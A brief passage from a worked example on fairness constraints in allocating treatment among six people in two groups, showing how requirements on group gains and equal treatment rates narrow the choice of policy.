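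For the six people, requiring a total gain of at least 2 in group b rules out treating person 5. With equal treatment rates, the best policy then treats only persons 1 and 4, and group a's gain falls to 5. If the agency also guarantees group a the gain of 9 it had without a constraint, the only policy left is the unconstrained one, under which the groups' treatment rates differ by 2/3.
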